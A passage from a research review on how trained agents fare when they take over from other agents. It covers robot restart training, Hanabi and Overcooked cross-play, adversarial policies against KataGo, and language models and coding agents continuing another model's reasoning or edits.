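The second row is a control for the possibility that STA helps only by preserving old experience. The larger memory gave mixed results, which rules that out. The benefit comes from acting again from the old states, and on Humanoid, choosing which states to restart from adds about as much as restarting itself. STA did not hurt ordinary performance. Its humanoids averaged 5,899 points, compared with 5,650 for plain SAC, and fell in 0.45% of ordinary episodes instead of 0.62%.

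On the other two robots, STA did worse than practice with sixteen pretrained agents. After tuning, STA failed from 7.33% of the states reached by SAC strangers on Walker2d and 9.80% on Hopper, compared with 5.38% and 2.59% for the agents that had practised with pretrained agents. The Hopper result fits the weak signal from Q values there, since the lowest of five nearly equal estimates is a poor guide to which state is hardest. It also fits the idea that sixteen agents cover most ways of hopping but only a fraction of the ways a humanoid can run.

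The tuning makes the published results look somewhat better than they should. Lan and colleagues tried four settings for how far a candidate's score may fall below the highest threshold so far, and they seem to have picked the best one for each robot using the same groups of strangers for which they report results. This hardly matters on Humanoid, where even the worst setting gave a failure rate of 9.10% with SAC strangers. On Hopper with TD3 strangers, the rate ranged from 13.8% to 28.5%, which is close to plain SAC's 31.9% at the high end.

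The "±" figures in the paper's main results table make STA's advantage look less certain than it is. The ranges, 38.0 ± 33.9% for plain SAC and 5.77 ± 23.3% for STA, overlap heavily, but they show two different kinds of spread. Only the STA figure is the spread of single pass-or-fail trials, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with $p = 0.0577$, so the overlap is no reason to doubt that STA helped.

Later work also uses restarts in training. *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions* (2025) points out that a good run may depend on a few critical states that an agent rarely reaches from the usual start, which slows learning. It resets the simulator to a different set of starting states during training and measures robustness from a third, broader set. Testing from separate states is useful because a policy might do well from the states it practised and badly from others.

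*Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (2026) sets up a cleaner comparison than the one between random and low-Q restarts. It compares three kinds of agents in a card-based video game: agents that always start afresh, agents whose restarts are spread evenly over different situations, and agents that restart more often in situations where they tend to lose. The two restarting methods differ only in how they allocate restarts, and the design was fixed before training. The final test uses complete games, so it measures how restarts affect ordinary performance, not takeovers. Restarts also take simulator time that the agents' training budget does not include, because the program has to replay the actions that led to an old state to return to it.

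No one seems to have published a relay evaluation of a newer restart method since 2023, so STA's results on the simulated robots are still the best available.

### Recovery training and failure detection in robots

An agent that cannot practise in a simulator may still be able to learn to recover. *Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Yao and Tan, 2023) describes a method for agents that learn only from recorded runs. The method adds a little random noise to a recorded state but leaves the next recorded state unchanged. A model then learns which action should lead from the shifted state to that next state, and the agent is penalized for choosing very different actions. In effect, the agent learns to steer back towards the recorded states.

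In one test, agents took 5, 10 or 20 random actions, to simulate a push, and then carried on. On Hopper, three methods had almost the same normal score, between 111 and 113. After the longest push, the score fell by 51% for an agent trained with a standard offline method, by 21% for one trained with an earlier recovery method and by 6% for one trained with the new method. Agents with similar normal scores can therefore differ greatly in how well they recover. However, a push is a smaller change than a takeover. The recorded action is only approximately right for a shifted state and becomes less accurate as the shift grows, so the new method may not prepare an agent for an entirely different gait.

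*SafeExplorer* (2026) comes closer to a takeover. While one policy learns a task, a second policy takes control when the robot is about to fall. In the paper's Walker2d study, a test that needs little compute predicted how well the whole system worked with each candidate for the second policy. The test places the candidate in states where the learning policy was heading for a fall and counts how often the candidate saves the robot. A developer could also compare candidates by the return they earned in their own training, but this return did not predict how well the whole system worked.

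*SafeExplorer* also warns that a recovery policy's results depend on where the test states come from. States sampled by the designer may all have the robot facing up, while the learning policy can leave it face down. Training the recovery policy also took many steps, 3 million on Ant and 10 million on Go1, another four-legged robot, and the robots fell during that training as well.

Recovery training could also make a policy worse at its ordinary task. *FailPoint-X* (2026) checks for this in robot policies that learn from recordings of people taking over after a failure. It scores each policy twice, once from states where a failure has begun and once from ordinary starting positions. A policy that had learned to recover but forgotten part of its original task would score well from the failure states and badly from the ordinary ones.

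Other systems leave the main policy unchanged and call a separate recovery module when something seems wrong. *RESETTLE* (2026) shares one module among several robot policies in each test setting, but sets a separate alarm threshold for each policy. The threshold is the 95th percentile of a signal measured on training data, so about 5% of familiar moments would exceed it. Separate thresholds avoid assuming that the same reading means the same danger for every policy, but they would not solve the problem with the SAC humanoids, whose estimates shifted with the stranger even though the test agents stayed the same.

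An accurate alarm is useful only if some action can still prevent the failure. The safety models in *REVERSAL-BENCH* detected danger accurately from camera images and the robot's state, but stepping in worked only when the robot could still avoid the trap. Otherwise, the alarm could do no more than call a human for help.

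## What happens when unfamiliar agents play alongside the policy?

In many games the policy acts from the first move, but an unfamiliar partner or opponent may still lead it into unfamiliar states. Unlike the agent that the policy replaces in a takeover, the partner or opponent keeps acting alongside the policy.

An unfamiliar player also changes how the game responds to the policy's actions. Suppose the other player follows a policy $\sigma$. From the first agent's point of view, the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$ is

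$$T_\sigma(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \sigma(b \mid s)\,T(s' \mid s, a, b),$$

where $b$ runs over the other player's possible actions. (This assumes that both players see the whole state. With hidden cards, each acts on what it has seen so far.) A new $\sigma$ gives the agent new dynamics, whereas a takeover gives it only a new starting state. The right action with one partner can be the wrong one with another in exactly the same state, so even an agent that had practised in every state could fail.

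### Self-play and cross-play in Hanabi

Researchers usually train agents for such games through self-play, in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself or with partners that learn alongside it. The self-play score is the average return of agents that trained together. To get the cross-play score, a tester pairs agents from separate training runs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define it for two trained pairs, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, as

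$$XP(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(J(\pi_1^1, \pi_2^2) + J(\pi_2^1, \pi_1^2)\Big),$$

where the superscripts mark the first and second seats at the table. A large gap between the two scores means that the agents depend on habits they formed in training.

The best-known example comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. A player can use a turn to give a partner a hint about the colour or rank of their cards. The team scores up to 25 points by playing the cards in each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, and the game ends early after three wrong cards. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained twelve agents with each of four methods (four network designs, with three random seeds each) and had every pair play 10,000 games.

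| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD, a leading self-play method of the time | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores differ by at most 0.16 points, while the cross-play scores range from near zero to almost the full self-play score. Someone choosing a method by self-play score alone would have had no reason to avoid plain SAD.

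Part of the drop comes from mixing network designs. Hu and colleagues also tested a published self-play agent that scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed only in their seed. They had picked this agent for its high cross-play score, so a typical one may do worse. The same agent played with 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. The average score was 9.15, and 85% of games ended early because the team made three mistakes. With an agent trained with Other-Play, the same people averaged 15.75 points and 45% of games ended early. The people's own mistakes must account for some of the lost points, but they can't explain the difference between the two agents.

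### Incompatible conventions

Swapping the blue and red cards would leave Hanabi unchanged, so the rules give no reason to attach a meaning to one colour rather than another. Agents that train together settle on meanings anyway, because it helps them score. In one pair of SAD agents trained in separate runs, the first hinted at the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, and the second took that hint as an instruction to play the second card. Either convention works if both players share it, but a few hints are enough to lose the game if they don't.

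Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simpler game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents learn to pull one of the nine, since that scores a full point in training. Two agents from separate runs match about one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. Pulling the tenth lever would score 0.9 with any partner who reasoned the same way, but self-play agents never learn to choose it because it scores less in training.

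Other-Play changes the training objective to

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big],$$

where $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as a permutation of Hanabi's colours. A convention about one particular colour no longer pays, because the partner may see that colour as another. Some private conventions survive. One agent trained this way used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which no relabelling can disturb.

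Agents can also learn conventions from people. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two Hanabi agents built with human data outscored human experts when both the agents and the experts were paired with unfamiliar people. Experts did better than the agents when the partner was an expert, though there were few games of each kind.

### Overcooked

In the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen and earn 20 points for each onion soup they deliver. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained agents in self-play on five kitchen layouts. They also built two models that imitate human players, each from a separate set of recordings of people. One model was the training partner for a second group of agents, and the other took the place of a human in the test.

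The self-play agents scored very well when paired with themselves and far worse with the human stand-in. Some loss was unavoidable because the stand-in, an imitation of a person, plays imperfectly. To measure that loss, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with the stand-in. Its score shows what an agent could achieve with that partner, much as another agent's successful run from a state shows that the state is controllable. The self-play agents fell well short of that score, while agents trained with the other human model came closer.

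These failures came from habits that look minor. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited there for soup while its partner filled the bottom one. In another, it relied on everyone walking round the counter in one direction, and kept colliding with people until they gave way.

A study with 60 people found a weaker version of the same result. Agents trained with a human model did better than self-play agents in three kitchens and about as well in the other two. The analysis left out games in which people seemed to be obstructing the agent on purpose. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite statistically significant ($p = 0.06$). Carroll and colleagues think people adapted to the self-play agents' habits, which the imitation model couldn't do.

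### Unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar states?

Another possible explanation for Carroll and colleagues' result is that human models help by exposing the agent to more varied states, whether or not the models resemble humans. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *OvercookedV2* and found a good deal of support for it.

Ten PPO agents trained in ordinary self-play. Another ten trained on episodes that began from states reached when agents in the group played with one another. Each agent still practised only with itself, so it had no chance to agree on conventions with the others. The table gives the average scores.

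| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Ordinary cross-play | Self-play after practice from cross-play states | Cross-play after practice from cross-play states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

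In the three kitchens where unfamiliar partners had trouble, practice from the new states raised cross-play scores by between 40% and 137%. Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor coverage of states caused most of the gap between self-play and cross-play. The evidence is clearest in Forced Coordination, where the gap almost disappeared. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, cross-play scores were still about a quarter below self-play scores. The test favoured the method somewhat, because the partners came from the same group that had supplied the practice states. Lan and colleagues gave their humanoids similar practice but tested them with partners from outside the practice group.

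The two explanations have different consequences for takeovers. A disagreement about conventions needs two players, so it mostly goes away once the stranger stops acting, but unfamiliar states remain. Overcooked is therefore closer to the relay evaluation than Hanabi is, even though Hanabi's scores are more dramatic. Gessler and colleagues also built a version of Overcooked with hidden information, in which covering more states is not enough and agents have to work out how to communicate.

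### Which strangers to test with

A cross-play score depends on which unfamiliar partners are used. In the Cramped Room kitchen, independently trained agents work together almost perfectly. But when Gessler and colleagues tried the public demonstration of the 2019 agents in that kitchen, a person could bring the agents to a standstill by leaving plates on several counters. Other trained agents presumably rarely do this, so a test with them would miss the weakness.

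Wolski and colleagues examined whether unfamiliar agents need to come from different programmers. They wrote 22 variants of one training program, trained eight agents with each, and discarded the eleven variants whose agents played poorly with the partners they trained with. In Yokai, a newer cooperative game, agents from the same variant, which differed only in seed, averaged 4.89 points in cross-play. Agents from different variants averaged 4.85, so changing only the seed was about as hard a test as changing the code. All the agents used Other-Play, which is meant to remove arbitrary conventions, so the result may not hold for plain self-play.

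Other tests use less familiar partners. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a version of cross-play that pairs agents from different learning algorithms. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) offer Hanabi partners trained on a large set of human games. They keep these partners on their own server and release only 3,079 of the games, to keep developers from training with the test partners.

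### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

Strange behaviour by other agents should matter less in competition than in cooperation. In a small example from Carroll and colleagues, a competitive agent that plans for the worst case expects 3 points against a perfect opponent and gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, an agent that counts on a perfect partner expects 8 points but gets 1 if the partner makes a mistake. The competitive half of this argument holds only if the agent evaluates the worst case correctly, which a self-play agent learns to do against opponents like itself.

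KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned in this way and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. This adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions, and could query KataGo's network to predict its replies. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

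The adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before it. The adversary is otherwise a poor player and loses to human amateurs.

KataGo chooses moves by looking ahead, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. The table shows how often adversaries won at different settings, including against later versions that programmers had tried to protect.

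| Version of KataGo | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, unprotected | Original | No search | 100% |
| 2022, unprotected | Original | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022, unprotected | Original | 1 million | 82% |
| 2022, unprotected | Original | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, same defence | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
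| December 2023, same defence | New, without rings | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, same defence | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New, with rings | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New, with rings | 4,096 | 4% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. More search helped, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on good home hardware. The figures for one and ten million visits come from 50 games each, so the true rate behind the 72% could plausibly be from about 58% to 84%.

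### What the defences achieved

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a version with only 32 visits, but it regained many of its wins after further training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and found new ring attacks, as well as a different attack that makes KataGo give away two stones for no reason.

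Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of training, each time training KataGo against the latest adversary and then a new adversary against KataGo. The final version of KataGo beat every earlier adversary but lost 42% of games to the last one. As a third defence, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer to test whether the weakness came from the network's design. An adversary retrained against this program won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. They suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because playing only against an equal that chooses moves the same way gives a program little incentive to explore the positions these adversaries exploit.

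Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two network designs in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* and lowered an adversary's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. A new adversary trained against the combined network might do better, as happened with the other defences. A search found no 2025 or 2026 test of KataGo against newly trained adversaries.

The defences did make attacks less reliable and increase the computing they required. One new adversary, trained with under 5% of the computing used to train KataGo, won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits but almost none at 4,096.

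### Ordinary strangers and searched-for opponents

Let $g(\sigma)$ be how often a policy fails when it plays with or against $\sigma$. Cross-play with a group of strangers $Q$ estimates the average, $\mathbb{E}_{\sigma \sim Q}[g(\sigma)]$. Training an adversary searches for the maximum, $\max_\sigma g(\sigma)$, but the failure rate the adversary achieves is only a lower bound on it. The adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo therefore doesn't measure how often ordinary opponents beat KataGo. If one opponent in a million built rings, those games could raise KataGo's average failure rate by at most one in a million. Go players had used KataGo since 2019 and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had found the weakness.

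Failing to find an adversary that beats a policy is also weak evidence that the policy is safe. In the nine-round experiment, three intermediate versions of KataGo looked fairly safe because the adversaries trained to beat them attacked poorly, but the last adversary beat all three.

An adversary can make a trained policy fail without physical contact between their robots. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), simulated robots competed in pairs, and adversaries reliably beat opponents trained in self-play, despite training for less than 3% as many steps as those opponents. The adversaries won by behaving in ways that produced unusual activity in the opponent's network, rather than by becoming strong players.

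KataGo and the Hanabi agents show that a policy can have an excellent average and still fail almost every time with a particular other player. Neither case measures a takeover failure rate. The KataGo adversary chooses its moves to make KataGo fail, whereas a running humanoid that hands over control isn't trying to make the next policy fail, and competent Go players seldom reach positions that contain the adversary's rings. In Hanabi, the unfamiliar partner isn't trying to cause failure, but it keeps giving hints and misreading the ones it receives. If a pair of SAD agents took over a half-finished game from another pair, the new pair would share conventions with each other, and only the hints already given could mislead them. Their score from there could be far better than the cross-play average of 2.52.

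## Do language models fail when they continue another model's work?

Language models take over one another's work when a chat service switches models mid-conversation, or when a programmer hands a half-finished task from a cheap model to a more capable one. They rarely fail when they continue another model's correct reasoning on a problem they can solve themselves. Their performance drops considerably when they continue a weaker model's work, but the evidence so far suggests that this is more because the work is poor than because it is unfamiliar.

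A language model chooses each piece of text based on all the text so far, so that text is part of the state. For a coding agent, which is a language model that also runs commands and edits files, the state includes the files. Return here is the solve rate, the share of tasks that the model completes correctly, and a failure is an unsolved task. Such failures are seldom catastrophic. Unlike a humanoid, which can't undo a fall, a coding agent that inherits bad edits can usually restore the original files, and a model that inherits bad algebra can redo the calculation.

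Language models inherit more than the running robots did, because they usually get the whole record of the previous work, often laid out as though they had written it themselves. They also vary more in ability than the robots did, and one model may solve a problem that another never solves. So a strong model's successful run doesn't show that a weaker model could have succeeded from the same point.

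### Recovering from a distraction

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested 15 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. All of them are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. One of the two tests measures recoverability, the ability to return to a problem after a distraction. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a question by itself, and the tester keeps its reasoning if the answer is right.
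2. The tester cuts that reasoning off at 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80% of its length.
3. The same model reasons about a different question. The tester takes the first 20% of this reasoning and inserts it after the cut, following the words "Wait. Let me think".
4. The model continues from there, and passes if it answers the original question correctly.

The model can see the original question throughout. In the main version of the test, each of the 15 models had answered every question correctly in all eight attempts, so the questions' difficulty can't explain the failures.

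The table gives the math results in percent, ordered by benchmark score. The benchmark column averages five standard sets of math problems. The last column comes from a separate check, described later, in which models continued a stronger model's correct reasoning on problems they could solve alone.

| Model | Benchmark score | Recovery, own distraction | Recovery, other models' distraction | Success after correct reasoning |
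|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 47.5 | 60.6 | 68.8 | 98.5 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 54.1 | 81.4 | 79.9 | 98.4 |
| DeepMath-1.5B | 54.8 | 88.0 | 92.7 | 98.5 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 55.3 | 82.4 | 80.7 | 98.6 |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 59.2 | 95.2 | 91.7 | 99.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9 | 98.4 | 97.5 | 98.9 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 64.6 | 73.5 | 70.0 | 99.0 |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3 | 29.3 | 25.2 | 98.1 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 72.1 | 85.6 | 85.5 | 98.9 |
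| R1-Qwen-32B | 72.3 | 69.8 | 66.1 | 98.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.1 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 98.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 | 98.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0 | 71.8 | 73.8 | 98.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 81.1 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 98.4 |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6 | 33.4 | 33.9 | 98.1 |

AM-Thinking-32B has the highest benchmark score but recovers in only a third of cases, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovers almost every time. The average recovery rate is 74.9% on math and 59.1% on coding questions.

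Li and Goyal's figures support the claim that benchmark scores don't predict recovery, which is more modest than their own claim that stronger models are often more fragile. Spearman's rank correlation between benchmark scores and recovery is −0.21 for math and −0.40 for coding, but with 14 or 15 models it would have to be beyond about ±0.5 to be statistically significant. Without AM-Thinking-32B and LIMO-32B, the two models worst at recovering, the math correlation is −0.02. It is also zero on a second set of questions, which Li and Goyal chose separately for each model. The models aren't independent either, since several learned from the same teacher or were derived from one another.

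The parallel with the relay evaluation is limited in two ways. The distracting text comes from the model itself, not a stranger. It also concerns another question, so it doesn't lead to the answer, while a relay test uses only states from which the stranger went on to succeed. When Li and Goyal took the distractions from five other models instead, 14 of the 15 recovery rates changed by less than five percentage points. Who wrote the text mattered little, so the models must have been failing because of the change of subject, which for a robot would be most like a hard push.

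Distractions did the most harm at the start. R1-Qwen-32B recovered from 21.0% of distractions placed before any of its own reasoning, but from 70.5% of those placed a fifth of the way through. Models tend to open by restating the question, and Li and Goyal suspected that models need this restatement to recover. When Li and Goyal kept the model's own first paragraph, R1-Qwen-32B's recovery rate for distractions at the start rose to 74.5%, and the rates of all the other models rose too.

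Recovery from later distractions also changed in this version of the test, even though the first paragraph should already have been in place. Qwen3-30B-A3B's recovery rate fell from 95.5% to 66.0% for distractions at the 80% mark. Something besides the first paragraph therefore seems to have differed between the two versions, which makes the size of the improvement at the start less certain.

### Continuing correct reasoning

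Li and Goyal's other test measures guidability, whether a model can build on correct reasoning to solve problems beyond its own ability. For each model, they chose problems it solved at most once in eight attempts, gave it the first 20, 40, 60 or 80% of a stronger model's correct reasoning, and let it continue. The five best models were excluded because they had too few unsolved problems. With the partial reasoning, none of the other ten models solved more than 9.2% of the math problems that all ten had failed on their own.

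Under the definition used for robots, these states are controllable because the stronger model went on to succeed from them, so the takeover failure rate is over 90%. But the models had already failed on nearly all of their own attempts at these problems, so this is not an example of a good average hiding a weakness after takeovers.

Each model solved between 20% and 35% of its own set of hard math problems. Even these scores overstate the models' ability, because 18.6% of the extracts already contained the answer. Coding scores were higher. But when Li and Goyal made seven models answer immediately after the extract, three did about as well as when they could keep reasoning.

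A check in the appendix comes much closer to a relay evaluation. The models received a stronger model's partial reasoning on problems they had solved alone in all eight attempts, and they succeeded in 98.1% to 99.7% of cases. Even AM-Thinking-32B, which usually failed to recover from a distraction, failed only 1.9% of the time. Some of these failures would probably have happened even if the models had worked alone, since a model that solves a problem 98% of the time still has an 85% chance of solving it eight times in a row.

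These takeovers were easy in several ways. The problems were not too hard for the models, and the longer extracts may have contained the answer. A language model can also ignore the inherited text and solve the problem from the beginning, while a humanoid has to continue from the posture it is in. Even so, if another author's text by itself caused failures, as another agent's gait did for the humanoids, some of the 15 models should have failed much more often.

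*Reasoning that Travels* (2026) also found that partial reasoning from another model helps, though it is hard to tell why. The study gave a model longer and longer beginnings of another model's reasoning, then either required an immediate answer or let the receiving model reason further first. When it could reason further, the partial reasoning improved results on all the benchmarks. Sometimes the receiving model copied an answer already in the text, sometimes it used the text as a starting point, and sometimes its success depended mainly on what it already knew.

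*Reasoning Relay* (2025) reports larger losses when a model continues the work of a model from another family. Gemma-3-1B reached the right answer 36.2% of the time when it continued from the first quarter of a solution by Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 60.8% when a single model wrote the full solution. The paper attributes such losses to differences in how the families reason. A simpler explanation is that a model with one billion parameters had to complete the remaining three-quarters of a solution begun by a model with 70 billion. Still, Gemma-3-1B reached 41.8% when it continued from the first quarter of a solution by Gemma-3-4B, which is much smaller than Llama-3.1-70B, so the family may make some difference.

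### How training affects recovery

To find out why recovery varies so much, Li and Goyal trained small models by distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a larger teacher model. The students were versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, trained only on correct solutions. The teachers were AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, which have similar benchmark scores.

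The students' benchmark scores also ended up close together. But from step 300 of training onwards, students of AM-Thinking recovered from distractions significantly less often than the others, just as AM-Thinking recovered less often than the other teachers. Students with 7 billion parameters showed the same gap. No student was trained on wrong answers, so the weakness must have come from AM-Thinking's way of reasoning, and checking only its answers would not have revealed it.

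Reinforcement learning closed the gap. Once further imitation no longer helped AM-Thinking's students, Li and Goyal trained them with rewards for correct answers. Recovery improved by 15 to 29 percentage points, while benchmark scores improved by only 5 to 8. Li and Goyal suggest, but did not test, that a student that imitates correct solutions never learns what to do after a mistake, whereas reinforcement learning exposes it to its own mistakes and rewards it for recovering. Reinforcement learning does not guarantee good recovery, because AM-Thinking-32B also went through it after distillation and still recovers poorly.

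Their last experiment varies the amount of training data. LIMO-32B, the worst of the 15 models at recovering, had learned to reason from just 817 carefully chosen examples. Li and Goyal trained 3-billion-parameter models on about 600 or 800 such examples and on sets of more than 8,000. With the small sets, recovery varied widely between checkpoints whose benchmark scores were nearly the same. The larger sets gave steadier recovery, though not always better. As with D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers, someone who picks the checkpoint with the best benchmark score may get a fragile one.

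### When a stronger model takes over from a weaker one

Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, studied coding agents that switch models mid-task. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects, with automatic tests that check whether each has been resolved. They paired a cheap model with a more capable one from the same company: Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. These are among the newest models in the handover tests found for this report.

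The switch came at one of seven points, set by how long the starting model usually takes when it works alone. At the earliest point, 5% of its solo runs on tasks of similar difficulty had ended, and at the latest, 50% had. Even the earliest switches came fairly late. On medium-difficulty tasks, Haiku had taken 35 steps by then, out of a median of 66, and Luna had taken 8, out of a median of 11.

The first model's file edits always stayed in place. The researchers varied whether the second model received all of the first model's text, a summary written by the first model, a summary written by the second model, or none of the text. In the last case, a short message told the second model that another agent had worked on the task and that its changes were still in the files. If the first model finished before the switch point, no takeover happened, so the comparison uses only tasks on which the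 switch took place under all four arrangements. Each model's solo results come from the same tasks.

The table shows the share of tasks solved, in percent, averaged over the seven switch points.

| Arrangement | Haiku, then Opus | Luna, then Sol | Opus, then Haiku | Sol, then Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 60.7 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 63.6 |
| Stronger model alone | 79.2 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 85.8 |
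| Files and full text | 69.2 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 81.0 |
| Files and outgoing model's summary | 71.8 | 68.8 | 66.8 | 79.8 |
| Files and incoming model's summary | 69.6 | 68.8 | 63.7 | 80.4 |
| Files only | 72.4 | 79.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |

With the full text, Opus failed on 30.8% of tasks, compared with 20.8% when it worked alone. Sol's failure rate roughly doubled, from 16.3% to 32.5%. These increases are serious for stronger models brought in to rescue the work, but they are far smaller than the humanoids'.

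Ganz and colleagues express such results as quality recovery, the share of the gap between the two models that a takeover closes:

$$\text{quality recovery} = 100 \times \frac{R_{\text{takeover}} - R_{\text{weak}}}{R_{\text{strong}} - R_{\text{weak}}},$$

where each $R$ is a solve rate on the same tasks. It is 0 if the takeover achieves no more than the weaker model alone, and 100 if it matches the stronger model alone. For Opus after Haiku, the averages in the table give $(69.2 - 60.7)/(79.2 - 60.7)$, or 46%. The researchers calculate the measure at each switch point before averaging, which gives 47% for Opus and 36% for Sol.

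The loss was larger when the switch came later. Opus with the full text solved 7 percentage points fewer tasks than Opus alone at the three earliest switch points, and 12 points fewer at the four latest. For Sol, the shortfall rose from 11 points to 20. For the Claude pair, it would have been better to discard Haiku's work at the switch and start again with Opus. That would have solved as many tasks as Opus alone at an average cost of $0.90 per task, including the cost of Haiku's work. Continuing with the full text cost $1.61 per task and solved fewer.

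### Unfamiliar text or bad work?

The files-only arrangement separates the effect of the inherited text from that of the inherited edits. It also more closely matches the robot relay, where the new agent received the current situation without its history. Removing Haiku's text while keeping its edits raised Opus's solve rate by 3.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.0) and Sol's by 12.2 points (9.2 to 15.4). The text therefore accounts for about a third of Opus's ten-point loss and three-quarters of Sol's sixteen-point loss. Most of the rest presumably comes from the edits, though a model that receives no text also has to work out what the other agent has done.

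Haiku's text may have done harm because it contained a less capable model's wrong guesses and dead ends, rather than because it was unfamiliar to Opus. A human engineer who inherits a mistaken diagnosis may waste a day on it even if the previous engineer wrote exactly as she does. Isolating the effect of unfamiliarity would require a takeover between equally capable models, but Ganz and colleagues always paired a weak model with a strong one.

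The step counts suggest what went wrong in the GPT pair. Luna had taken about 10 steps before the switch. Sol then took about 7 more to finish with the full text, but about 15 without it, nearly as many as the 17 it takes to do a whole task alone. Sol may have accepted Luna's account of the problem when it had the text, and investigated for itself when it didn't. The Claude pair didn't show this pattern, as Opus took about 27 steps in both cases.

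Ganz and colleagues also tested whether Opus did worse because it treated Haiku's words as its own. They kept the full text and added a message saying that a different model had produced the earlier work. Opus's solve rate rose only from 69.3% to 70.5%, so most of the loss remained.

An experiment with web searches gives stronger evidence that content matters more than authorship. Luna and Sol answered 200 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. When Sol took over a search with Luna's full text, it closed 95.8% of the gap between the two models, compared with 36% in coding, although Luna's text was just as unfamiliar to Sol in both settings. A useful page helps Sol even if Luna found it, while a wrong theory about a software fault can mislead the next model. The comparison is only suggestive, because it uses one run per question and two switch points.

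The stronger model, Opus, also did well when it took over from Haiku in conversations where the user revealed the requirements one at a time. It closed 86% of the gap between the two models on 535 such tasks. The last requirement always arrived after the switch, so Haiku could not have settled on a complete solution too early.

### When a weaker model takes over from a stronger one

Weaker models did better when they continued a stronger model's work than when they worked alone, which suggests that unfamiliar text is not the main problem. Haiku solved 65.6% of tasks when it continued from Opus's edits and full text, compared with 54.6% by itself. Luna solved 81.0% after taking over from Sol, compared with 63.6% by itself. Both models failed less often after a takeover than on their own runs, whereas the humanoids failed more often.

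Removing the stronger model's text while keeping its edits lowered the solve rate by 4.7 points for Haiku and 5.6 for Luna. Both used extra steps to rediscover what the stronger model had already found. Luna probably gained more overall because more of the work was already done when it took over. On tasks of medium difficulty, the earliest switch came after 10 of Sol's usual 15 steps and after 8 of Opus's usual 23.

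Ganz and colleagues ran each arrangement once per task, so they can't tell how much the outcome would vary if the same model repeated the same takeover. Their confidence intervals account for variation between tasks, and the effect of removing the text is statistically clear for both pairs of models in both directions.

### Interrupted tasks between models of similar size

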